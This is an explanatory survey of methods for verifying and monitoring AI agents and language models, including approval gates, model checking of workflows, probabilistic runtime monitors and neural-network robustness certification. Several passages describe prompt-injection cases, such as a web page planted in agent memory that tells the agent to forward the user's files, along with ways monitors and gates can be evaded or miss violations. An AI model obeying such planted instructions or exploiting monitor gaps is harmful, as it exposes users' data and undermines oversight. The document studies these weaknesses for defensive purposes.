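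The approval counts are based on a user who says yes to everything a successful run needs, so they measure interruptions, not how well people judge requests. Willison doubts that people judge well when they are asked constantly, since they may start agreeing to everything. He cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag.

### PerMIT and long-term memory

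An agent that remembers things between sessions gives an attacker more time. *PerMIT* (October 2026) illustrates this with a user who saves a dentist's phone number. The agent looks up the dentist online and stores in its memory a page that contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a sister, and its memory search may retrieve the planted instruction.

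Under PerMIT, the main model receives only a meaningless reference to the page's text. If the model puts that reference into an email, a gate shows the exact text that would be sent and its source. The user, or a second model acting for the user, can accept the phone number or reject the planted instruction. If they accept, PerMIT saves a trusted copy that the agent can use again with the same tool.

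The system comes with two theorems. The first, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved, character for character, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, is a form of non-interference. It compares two runs with the same user input, the same random choices and the same trusted memory, but different untrusted content:

    same display record  ⇒  same behaviour of the main model

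The display record contains everything the gate showed and every decision made there. Untrusted memory can therefore influence the model only through what appears at the gate. Unlike explicit secrecy, this theorem covers the model's choice of tools as well as the values it passes on. It limits an attacker's influence on the agent, but it does not prevent the agent's choices from revealing secrets.

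| Status | Parts of PerMIT |
|---|---|
| Checked in Lean | Both theorems for a single user, for any attack, any behaviour of the main model and runs of any length |
| Proved only on paper | Approving values in batches during a full run, approvals that outlast an aborted call, comparisons that start mid-run, and memory shared among many users |
| Assumed | Labels match the true source, stored entries never change, the gate displays values faithfully, and the deployed software matches the Lean model |

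Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value really intends it for that tool.

One specification mistake found during the Lean work was a subtle leak. Originally, approving a memory entry changed its label but kept its identification number. The main model could see that number, and an attacker could change it by planting more entries beforehand. PerMIT now creates a copy whose number doesn't depend on untrusted entries.

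An approval applies to a value and a tool, regardless of the purpose, the time or the other values in the call, so it carries over to later situations more freely than a user might expect. Suppose a user approves the text of a salary list for an email to Ben, and later approves an accountant's address for a different email. The agent can then send the salary list to the accountant without asking again, and both theorems still hold.

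PerMIT's developers tested the system on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory. No attack succeeded on any of four main models when a language model acted as the judge at the gate. Even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so the benchmark barely tests the judge. The developers have not yet tested attackers who keep revising their text to get past a particular judge. A weaker judge rejects more of the useful memories. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, the score for useful memory functions was 96 out of 100 with a perfect judge, 90 when Sonnet judged for itself, and 77 to 80 with two small Qwen models as judges.

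## Checking plans and workflows by exploring their states

A gate allows or blocks each tool call when the agent proposes it. It can block a forbidden refund, but it can't show a shop in advance whether its agent's workflow leads to one or gets stuck halfway. Model checking looks for both problems before the agent runs, by exploring every state that a description of the system can reach.

### The key in the locked car

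Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a car's locking system in the input language of PAT (Process Analysis Toolkit), a model checker. The requirement was that nobody can lock the key inside the car. Every action in the description has a guard, a condition that must hold before the action can happen. For leaving the key in the car, GPT-4o wrote:

    [key == i && owner[i] == near]  leavekey  {key = incar}

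The guard lets owner i leave the key in the car when owner i has the key and is near the car. It has no condition on the door, so the owner can put the key into a locked car.

A version with one owner is small enough to check by hand. The owner is outside or inside the car, the key is with the owner or lying in the car, and the door is open or locked, which makes eight states. Suppose that the owner needs the key to open the door from outside but not from inside, that getting in or out takes an open door, and that the owner can pick up the key when inside or when the door is open. On paper, each state would be a dot and each action an arrow to another dot. The last column lists where the arrows lead once the guards are right:

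| State | Owner | Key | Door | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | outside | with owner | locked | B |
| B | outside | with owner | open | A, C, D |
| C | outside | in car | open | B, E |
| D | inside | with owner | open | B, F |
| E | inside | in car | open | C, D, G |
| F | inside | with owner | locked | D |
| G | inside | in car | locked | E, F |
| H (forbidden) | outside | in car | locked | |

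A model checker starts at A, follows every arrow and records each new state. GPT-4o's guard adds an arrow from A straight to H, so the checker stops at H and returns the steps that led there. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the corresponding error trace from PAT, and it tightened two guards. The owner can now leave the key in the car only if the door is open, and can lock the door only from inside or with the key in hand. Both guards are needed, because if the owner could lock the door without the key, he could leave the key in the open car and then lock it from outside, which leads from C to H. With both guards in place, the checker visits A to G and finds no new states, which shows that no sequence of actions, however long, reaches H.

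This result holds only for cars that match the description. Some real cars lock themselves after a while, and adding that behaviour would create an arrow from C to H.

Model checkers work on a Kripke structure, which is a precise version of the table. It has four parts, K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is the set of states, S₀ contains the starting states (here only A), R is the set of arrows, and L labels each state with the facts that hold in it. A path starts in S₀ and follows the arrows. Linear temporal logic makes statements about paths: "always p" means that p holds in every state on the path, and "eventually p" means that it holds in at least one. The requirement for the car is

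    always not (owner_outside and key_in_car and door_locked)

and K satisfies it if every path does.

Deleting the leavekey action would also satisfy this formula, but then nobody could put the key down in the car. A second requirement, that some path reaches a state with the key in the car, would rule out this repair. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) turns the car-key prototype into a full tool that handles both kinds of requirement. Users describe a system in ordinary language and list its properties, with the verdict they expect for each. One language model plans the formal description, another writes it, and PAT checks it. If a verdict differs from the expected one, the tool turns PAT's error trace into repair instructions, such as tightening a particular guard, and tries again up to five times. On 40 test systems, this worked better than having a language model write the description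 directly.

Such repairs make sense when the description is a design, because the engineers can then build the car to match. If it describes an agent that a shop already runs, tightening a guard in the description makes the check pass without changing how the agent behaves.

### Verifying a finished plan

Each verification task in the planning benchmark *PlanBench* gives a starting situation, a set of actions with their preconditions and effects, a goal and a proposed plan. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) simplified the task to deciding whether the plan is valid. A language model translates each task into a Kripke structure for the model checker NuSMV, with a counter that makes the actions happen in the planned order. The goal becomes the formula "eventually goal".

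NuSMV can search for a violation of up to k steps by putting the whole search into one logical formula:

    Init(s₀) and Trans(s₀, s₁) and ... and Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)
        and not Property(s₀, ..., sₖ)

The formula describes a run that starts in a legal state, makes k legal moves and violates the property, so any solution is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the system has no violation of that length, though a longer one might exist. This limit doesn't matter for a plan with a fixed number of steps.

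| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and model checking: F1 score | 51.48% | 96.30% |
| Translation and model checking: no verdict | 34.61% | 6.87% |
| Model judges the plan directly: F1 score | 79.95% | 99.65% |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of approved plans that are valid) with recall (the share of valid plans that are approved). It excludes plans whose translations NuSMV could not read. If those count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking drops from 95.9% to about 89%, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged the plans itself. Model checking therefore made the verdicts less accurate and took about three times as long.

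In return, it produces a formal model that people can inspect and recheck. The model is useful only if it matches the plan, which Ramani and colleagues did not establish. They found several cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully capturing the plan's meaning. A correct verdict is weak evidence of a faithful translation, because checking a faulty model can still yield the right yes-or-no answer.

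The test also made little use of model checkers' main strength, exploring all the states of a system that can branch. A plan with a fixed order and known effects has only one path, so an ordinary program could simulate it step by step and reach the same result.

### Checking a workflow before deployment

Many companies build their agents as workflow graphs. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges show which step may follow which. The language model may choose between edges but cannot add new ones. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly et al., 2026) describes a tool that extracts these graphs from four popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK), so developers don't have to write a separate description for a model checker.

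In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority mail to an email-sorting agent but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails still get replies, but normal ones stop at the draft without an error message. A gate would not detect this, since the agent doesn't attempt anything forbidden. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

For rules about order, the tool combines the graph with a small memory, like the one a runtime monitor keeps. Suppose a shop's graph contains these two paths:

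    start → classify → check_identity → refund
    start → classify → complaint → refund

Checking the rule that no refund may precede the identity check takes one bit of memory, which records whether the check has happened. The tool explores pairs of a node and a memory value. It reaches (refund, checked) along the upper path, which satisfies the rule, and (refund, unchecked) along the lower path, which violates it, so it reports the lower path. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of memory values, a product that never exceeded 24 in the study.

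Xavier and colleagues ran Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five (27.8%) had structural defects, such as dead ends or loops with no way out, and ten (55.6%) failed a rule requiring human approval. These figures don't show how common the problems are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose. Some of the ten that failed the approval rule did low-risk work that may not need approval.

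The approval rule only requires a human step somewhere in the graph, so a workflow can pass even if the agent can reach the refund tool without going through that step. An optional check removes every human step and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, some path avoids approval. This check still depends on recognizing the human steps. For LangGraph, Agentproof looks for "human" in a step's name, so it would miss one called "manager_approval".

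One of the study's 15 rules about order is meant to require approval before the agent deploys software, but it reads "deploy → eventually approve". Like the mistranslated identity rule, it lets the agent act first and meet the requirement later.

Unlike testing, Agentproof covers every path through a workflow. It found a missing review step that ten random simulated runs had missed. Structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, far larger than the test workflows, which had 5 to 12 nodes. The tool can raise false alarms because it assumes the agent can take every branch, including combinations that never occur together. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

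### Several agents at once

Agents that each follow a rule can still break it together. Suppose a shop has one agent for returns and another for complaints. Each agent first reads how much the shop has already refunded on an order, then pays only if the refund limit allows it. A customer who paid 40 for an order contacts both agents. The agents' four steps can happen in six sequences. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the shop refunds 40. In the other four, both agents read "0 refunded" before either pays, and the shop refunds 80.

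Checking each agent separately cannot reveal this problem, but a model checker that explores both together finds it immediately. PAT's language, for instance, can describe parallel processes and uninterruptible steps. The fix is to make the refund tool read and pay in one uninterruptible step.

Dantas and colleagues found little work of this kind for language model agents. They cite a system that checks how a language model divides tasks among several robots, looking for collisions and tasks in the wrong order. None of the seven verification and enforcement systems they compare fully covers interactions between agents, such as collusion or failures that spread between agents.

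Verifying agents' conversations first requires defining what counts as a state. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) proposes treating each contribution as a formal move that opens a topic, asserts something or closes the topic. A verifying agent questions the language model agent, or listens to its conversation with a person, and translates every assertion into a logical rule. It then checks whether these rules contradict the protocol or the required properties.

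For example, a shop's agent might say that a late delivery entitles a customer to store credit, and later that customers can exchange store credit for cash. Each statement may sound harmless, but together they imply that a late delivery entitles the customer to cash, which the shop's policy may forbid. Nieves and colleagues give a small abstract example of this kind and report no experiments. The approach can't work without translating real, untidy conversation into formal moves, which they call an open problem.

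### Why the number of states explodes

The car has eight states, but realistic systems have far more. Suppose each order in a shop has one of five statuses. Ten orders then have 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 million. A checker that explores a million states per second would finish in about ten seconds. Twenty orders have 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, which would take the same checker about three years. Adding agents also multiplies the number of states, because every state of one agent can occur with every state of the others.

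Engineers shrink the problem by leaving out detail. If orders don't affect each other, checking a single order with five states is enough. But if the shop limits how much a customer may receive across all orders, checking one order misses violations of that limit, so engineers need a different simplification.

According to Dantas and colleagues, the verified systems published so far handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies they reviewed applies model checking to tasks on the scale of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs in which an agent may take hundreds of actions. The difficulty comes from the agent's choices, not from length alone. A fixed sequence of a thousand steps has only one path, but an agent that picks one of ten tools at each of 30 steps has 10³⁰ possible sequences, even before counting different arguments and results.

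A fixed workflow graph is easier to check because it limits those choices and exists before the agent starts. A plan the agent makes during the task doesn't exist yet when the shop wants to check it, and may depend on results nobody has seen. For example, an agent may learn that it has to contact the bank only when a payment fails. Some frameworks also let an agent add steps to its graph while it runs. Xavier and colleagues point out that the earlier check may then no longer hold, so the software has to check the new graph or forbid such changes.

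A system can check a new plan before carrying it out and repeat the check whenever the agent changes the plan. Dantas and colleagues describe a method that does this for household robots by looking at a few actions at a time, and it worked best with a window of five actions. A window that short can catch a robot trying to put away a cup it hasn't picked up, but not a stove it turned on twenty actions earlier.

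A checker can also verify the software around an agent without knowing the agent's plan. Dantas and colleagues describe an approach that lets the language model make any choice at any point and specifies only what the surrounding software permits. If the identity rule holds for all those choices, it holds for any plan the agent produces. The checker immediately finds a path on which the agent pays a refund before the identity check if there is no gate. Once a gate is added, the check establishes that the gate and the tools together enforce the rule. It cannot establish that the agent will finish its task, because the description also allows the agent to do nothing useful.

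### From possible violations to probable ones

A model checker reports a path to a violation even if the agent takes that path only once in a million runs. If no gate can rule out every violation, a shop may want to know how likely one is. A Markov chain adds a probability P(s′ | s) to each arrow from a state s to a state s′. The probabilities of all arrows leaving a state add up to 1, and the next state depends only on the current one.

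Suppose a step of an agent's work violates a rule with probability 0.02, has to be retried with probability 0.08 and otherwise succeeds. Let x be the probability that the step ends in a violation, including after retries. A retry puts the agent back in the same position, so

    x = 0.02 + 0.08x
    x = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

A task with 50 such steps, each independent of the others, contains at least one violation with probability

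    1 − (1 − 0.0217)⁵⁰ ≈ 67%

To bring this below 1%, the shop would have to reduce the violation rate per step to about 1 in 5,000.

Assuming that steps fail independently is often unrealistic. If a detector for personal data misses an unusual phone number format once, it will probably miss it every time. Without any assumption about how the steps are related, the probability of at least one violation can be as low as 2.2%, if all the violations fall in the same runs, and it can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. For ten steps, that sum is 21.7%, close to the 19.7% that independence would give. For 50 steps, it is 109%, which is above 100% and so gives no useful limit.

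*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper limits for whole policies in which some facts come from unreliable detectors. These limits hold however the detectors' errors are related, but computing them requires knowing each detector's error rate. In tests with agents that use a terminal or other tools, the method balanced security and task completion better than earlier methods.

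### ProbGuard

A monitor can use a Markov chain to warn of a violation before it happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each situation to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. It then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination to another. For example, the robot turned the stove on next in 31 of the 184 cases where it was in the kitchen with the stove off, so that transition gets a probability of 16.85%.

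While the robot works, ProbGuard looks up its current state and uses the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that it will stay safe. If this falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. In one example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and its chance of staying safe is 86%, below the 90% threshold. The warning includes the rule and the risky step, so the language model can have the robot turn off the stove first.

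Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but mainly because it kept most runs from finishing. Warning the model instead reduced unsafe runs by about two thirds and completed tasks by one fifth. But the model could ignore the warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

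The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't run on a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in two scenarios they came only 0.34 and 0.01 seconds ahead, too late to do anything. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 70%, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms didn't help distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

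ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. If none of 30 runs contains a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. To avoid treating unseen moves as impossible, ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every move that makes sense. If a robot left a state ten times and always took the same one of two possible moves, the other move gets a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. This is sensible, but with so little data the added counts can affect the result as much as the observations do.

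Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving tests to be 95% confident that the computed probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. A stronger statistical guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, a robot with an 85% chance of staying safe might appear to have a 95% chance and pass a 90% threshold.

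### AgentGuard

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed once the agent is in use. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the probabilities during operation, because a proof made before deployment may no longer apply in real use. It uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. For example, an agent chooses to run a test suite, which then passes, fails or times out. After each batch of events, the model checker Storm recalculates figures such as the chance of success and the expected number of remaining steps. If that number is high, it suggests the agent is stuck in a loop, and the software can alert a person or stop the run.

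Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code in 75% of cases and looks for similar function calls in the other 25%. The paper demonstrates that the software can run but doesn't measure whether its predictions are accurate or prevent failures. Developers also have to define the states by hand.

AgentGuard reports the maximum probability of success, which can overstate an agent's actual chance of success because it assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose searching the code leads to a fix 20% of the time and looking for similar calls does so 60%. The maximum is 60%, but an agent that searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time succeeds only 30% of the time. For violations, the maximum is the cautious figure, because it assumes the agent makes the worst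 choices among those the process includes.

### When the agent, the prompt or the users change

A learned chain summarizes how a particular agent behaved with particular users. Suppose 90% of a shop's customers make ordinary requests, which lead to a violation 1% of the time, and 10% make complicated requests, which lead to one 13% of the time. The overall rate is 2.2%. If a holiday sale raises the share of complicated requests to 40%, the rate rises to 5.8%, even though the agent is the same. A new model or a reworded prompt can also change the rate within each group, and the old records don't show by how much. Statistical bounds on a model's outputs have the same limitation.

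Updating the chain helps, but slowly. If the shop has 10,000 old requests on record and adds 1,000 from the sale, the average over all of them rises only to 2.5%. Using only the most recent requests would reveal the change sooner, but the estimates would be less certain because there would be fewer observations for each arrow.

A chain can also be wrong when nothing has changed, because its states leave out something important. The ProbGuard paper lists this as a main threat to its results, and its statistical guarantees don't cover it. An attacker can also look for such omissions. Suppose an agent read a planted instruction twenty steps ago. If the chain's states record only the order's status and whether the customer has confirmed, this agent looks the same as one that read nothing unusual, and the chain gives both the same probability of a violation.

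An exhaustive check of a workflow graph covers every branch the model could take, whatever its probability, so a new model, a different prompt or an influx of unusual customers cannot create a path that the check missed. A shop that switches models has to collect new runs for its Markov chain, but it can keep the result for its workflow as long as the graph and the tools stay the same.

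## Proving properties of the language model itself

Workflow checks and gates on tool calls do not verify the model itself and cannot stop an agent from telling a customer something false. A proof about the model would therefore be useful.

In their roadmap, Zhang, Cai and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to prove properties of a language model. The model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the number of possible prompts is enormous, and there is no formal statement of how the model should behave.

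### How serious the three obstacles are

The easiest problem to deal with is that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The model uses an ordinary mathematical function to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most of the variation comes from then picking a token at random. A verifier can treat the random pick as one more input and require a property to hold for every possible pick.

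Verification can account for the randomness in a language model's replies by bounding the probability of an outcome. Suppose a program explores a model's possible replies to one prompt and adds up their probabilities. Replies that reveal a phone number account for 3%, harmless replies account for 90%, and the program hasn't reached the remaining 7%. The probability of a leak is then between 3% and 10%, with no statistical uncertainty. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes deterministic bounds for individual prompts.

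The number of prompts is a bigger problem. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. But that number alone doesn't rule out a proof. The short proof about the refund limit covers every sequence of calls because the tool's code treats them all alike. A verifier for a neural network has to find similar regularities in millions or billions of learned numbers, and better algorithms can help with that.

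No algorithm can supply the missing specification for honesty. Engineers could write a specification for verifying the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks because each network takes five numbers describing the situation of the aircraft and returns a score for each of five possible turn advisories. They wrote ten requirements in terms of these numbers. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, and honesty isn't a property of text alone. The sentence "your refund has been sent" is true only if the money has left the shop's bank account, and whether it is honest also depends on what information the model had.

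Researchers therefore usually prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input x don't change the network's decision:

    |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i   ⇒   decision(x′) = decision(x)

Verifiers can also look for the largest ε for which this holds, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes. They can check robustness without a definition of good behaviour because they use the network's decision on x as the reference. If that decision is wrong, the proof shows that the network is wrong about all the nearby inputs too.

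### Passing intervals through a network

Imagine a tiny network that sends a refund request to a human whenever its output y is positive. Its inputs are the amount a and the age of the customer's account b, both rescaled to small numbers. The network uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A verifier can follow all amounts from 1 to 2 and all account ages from 0 to 1 through the network at once:

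    h1 = ReLU(2a − b)       2a − b is in [1, 4]        h1 is in [1, 4]
    h2 = ReLU(b − a + 1)    b − a + 1 is in [−1, 1]    h2 is in [0, 1]
    y  = 2·h1 − h2                                     y is in [1, 8]

For example, it finds the lowest value of 2a − b by combining the smallest a with the largest b. Since y is always at least 1, the network sends every request in this range to a human.

Intervals don't record how values depend on each other, which makes the bounds too loose. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) in two places and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if x is between 1 and 2, each copy has the interval [1, 2], and the difference has the interval [−1, 1], because the calculation allows x = 1 in one copy and x = 2 in the other. Each layer of a deep network starts from the previous layer's overly wide intervals, so the bounds can quickly become useless.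 The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but are effective in practice.

A better verifier keeps formulas in terms of x. Between 1 and 2, ReLU(x) is the same as x, so the difference is x − x, or 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, ReLU has a kink at 0, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

    x/2  ≤  ReLU(x)  ≤  (x + 1)/2

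The difference between the two copies is then at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and at least −1/2. Plain intervals would again give −1 to 1.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at the kink. If x is negative, both copies are 0; otherwise, both equal x. The difference is therefore 0 for every x.

On a real network, the verifier first computes bounds for the whole input range. If they don't settle the question, it picks a neuron that might be on either side of its kink, splits the problem into two cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It stops working on a case once the bounds prove the property there. It also searches for inputs that violate the property. Splitting on n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, so the method works only if the bounds are tight enough to settle most cases early.

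### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition measures progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the regular track, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the regular track's 3,373 cases. The table shows its results on four benchmarks.

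| Networks | Parameters per network | Property | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten requirements for turn advisories | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, image recognition | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't change the result | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers, image recognition | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the result | 123 of 200 |
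| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 cases change only a single pixel, while the much smaller transformers have an architecture that is harder to bound. The transformer benchmark also excludes cases that a simple method can prove, so 123 of 200 understates how often verification succeeds on such networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the benchmark contains few or no cases with counterexamples, so it might not reveal when a tool wrongly reports that a network is robust. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

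The sentence classifiers come closest to an agent's work. One of them detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small classifier takes as input. The winner proved the property in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a set of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs don't cover the larger model, so they guarantee nothing about a paraphrase that it places outside the region.

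Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers this way for one benchmark. One version, meant to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For the version meant to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

These guarantees depend on the verifiers being correct. Two established tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, gave 94 and 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the competition's winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude write it over two months. The organizers want tools to eventually provide proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds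 at every step.

### From image classifiers to language models

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers are hard to bound. For each token, an attention layer computes a query and multiplies it with the keys of the other tokens to get scores. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from those tokens. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) traces the difficulty to the multiplication. If the query is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently for common kinds of input range, but if the query and the keys all vary, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

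Standard verifiers bound each operation separately and add up the worst cases, even if no single input causes all of them. This is the same error as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Ataei's method bounds the operations in an attention head together. On GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those of the standard linear method for all 144 heads, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But each bound covers only one head, so it doesn't bound the output of the whole model.

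In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They tested whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when all the numbers that encode the input text change slightly. For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that this token stays ahead of the rest of the model's top 20. For the other five, a search for attacks found changes that altered the result, so no sound method could have certified them. When they compared the token with the full vocabulary, they certified only 20 of the 50 inputs.

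The permitted changes were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Replacing even one word is a much larger change, so the certificate covers no prompt except the original. The results are also not quite proofs, because the method approximates the network with a linear function and estimates the approximation error from samples. It doubles that estimate as a safety margin. A provable bound on the error exists, but it is looser.

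The bounds get looser as models get larger. For one attention layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, although attacks failed in 91%. Each input took about 45 minutes. Memory is also a limit because standard tools need the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split this data across several processors, as companies do when training large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

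### Statistical certification

Sampling works for models of any size because it only requires running them. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to define a distribution of prompts, draw prompts from it independently, run the model on each, and count the acceptable answers. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen level of confidence.

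Suppose a shop draws 3,000 prompts and finds no failures. As with the thousand clean test conversations, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which such a result would have a probability of only 5%:

    (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05   ⇒   p ≈ 0.1%

With three failures among the 3,000, the upper bound would be about 0.26%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the shop would need about three million prompts without a failure.

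The bound applies to the average failure rate over the chosen distribution, but an attacker doesn't draw prompts from that distribution. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes the model reveal customer data. A test with 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of missing all such prompts, and the resulting bound of 0.1% is correct. But an attacker who finds one of these prompts can reuse it and make the model fail every time.

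A shop can include known attacks in its distribution, and the measured risk is then often high. *BEAVER* reports a test of five models on 300 prompts per task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the privacy task were risky for each model. The true share may be higher, because prompts that the verifier could not settle were counted as not risky. But a new kind of attack would still be outside the distribution.

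For a single prompt, one can try to bound the probability of a harmful reply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can compute this probability exactly, because there are too many possible replies. Ordinary sampling usually finds no harmful reply from a well-trained model, so it gives a lower bound of zero, which can't show that the model is unsafe. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful replies, which raises the lower bound while keeping it rigorous.

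Sampling can also protect against an attacker whose changes are limited. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for harmful requests that an attacker disguises by altering a few tokens or adding text at the end. The method makes many randomly altered copies of a request, has another model clean them up, and counts how many a detector recognizes as harmful. Because the random changes often hide the attacker's changes, a limited attack can lower that count only by a limited amount. A high enough count certifies the detector's result for every attack within the limit.

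Certifying a request takes a million samples. Testing 50 requests in each of several configurations took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence, but if errors are independent, the probability that all 50 are correct could be as low as about 60%. A certificate also covers only one request and its permitted variations, so a completely reworded request requires a separate certificate.

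### Compact proofs from understanding the mechanism

Verifiers treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what its parts do, and such an explanation could make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on small one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

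The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. If the model works by giving most of its attention to the largest number and copying it, a verifier can instead compare attention scores for pairs of numbers, check that the model copies each number correctly, and bound the effect of any attention that goes to the smaller numbers. This takes far less work because there are only 4,096 ordered pairs.

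*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation of the model and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The program must be sound for any explanation, so a bad explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so researchers can use the bounds to judge explanations.

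The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches a trained network perfectly, and the differences follow no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the largest possible error at every step. If ten steps each deviate by up to 0.1, it must allow for a total error of 1.0, even though deviations in random directions would typically add up to about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which would mean giving up a guarantee that covers every case. Their models also lacked the other main components of a language model, such as the layers between the attention layers.

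An explanation based on a few examples may also fail on slightly different inputs. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examined both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. They certified that small changes to the encoded input don't shift the first head's main focus in any of the 60 sentences, but they could certify this for the second head in only one sentence.

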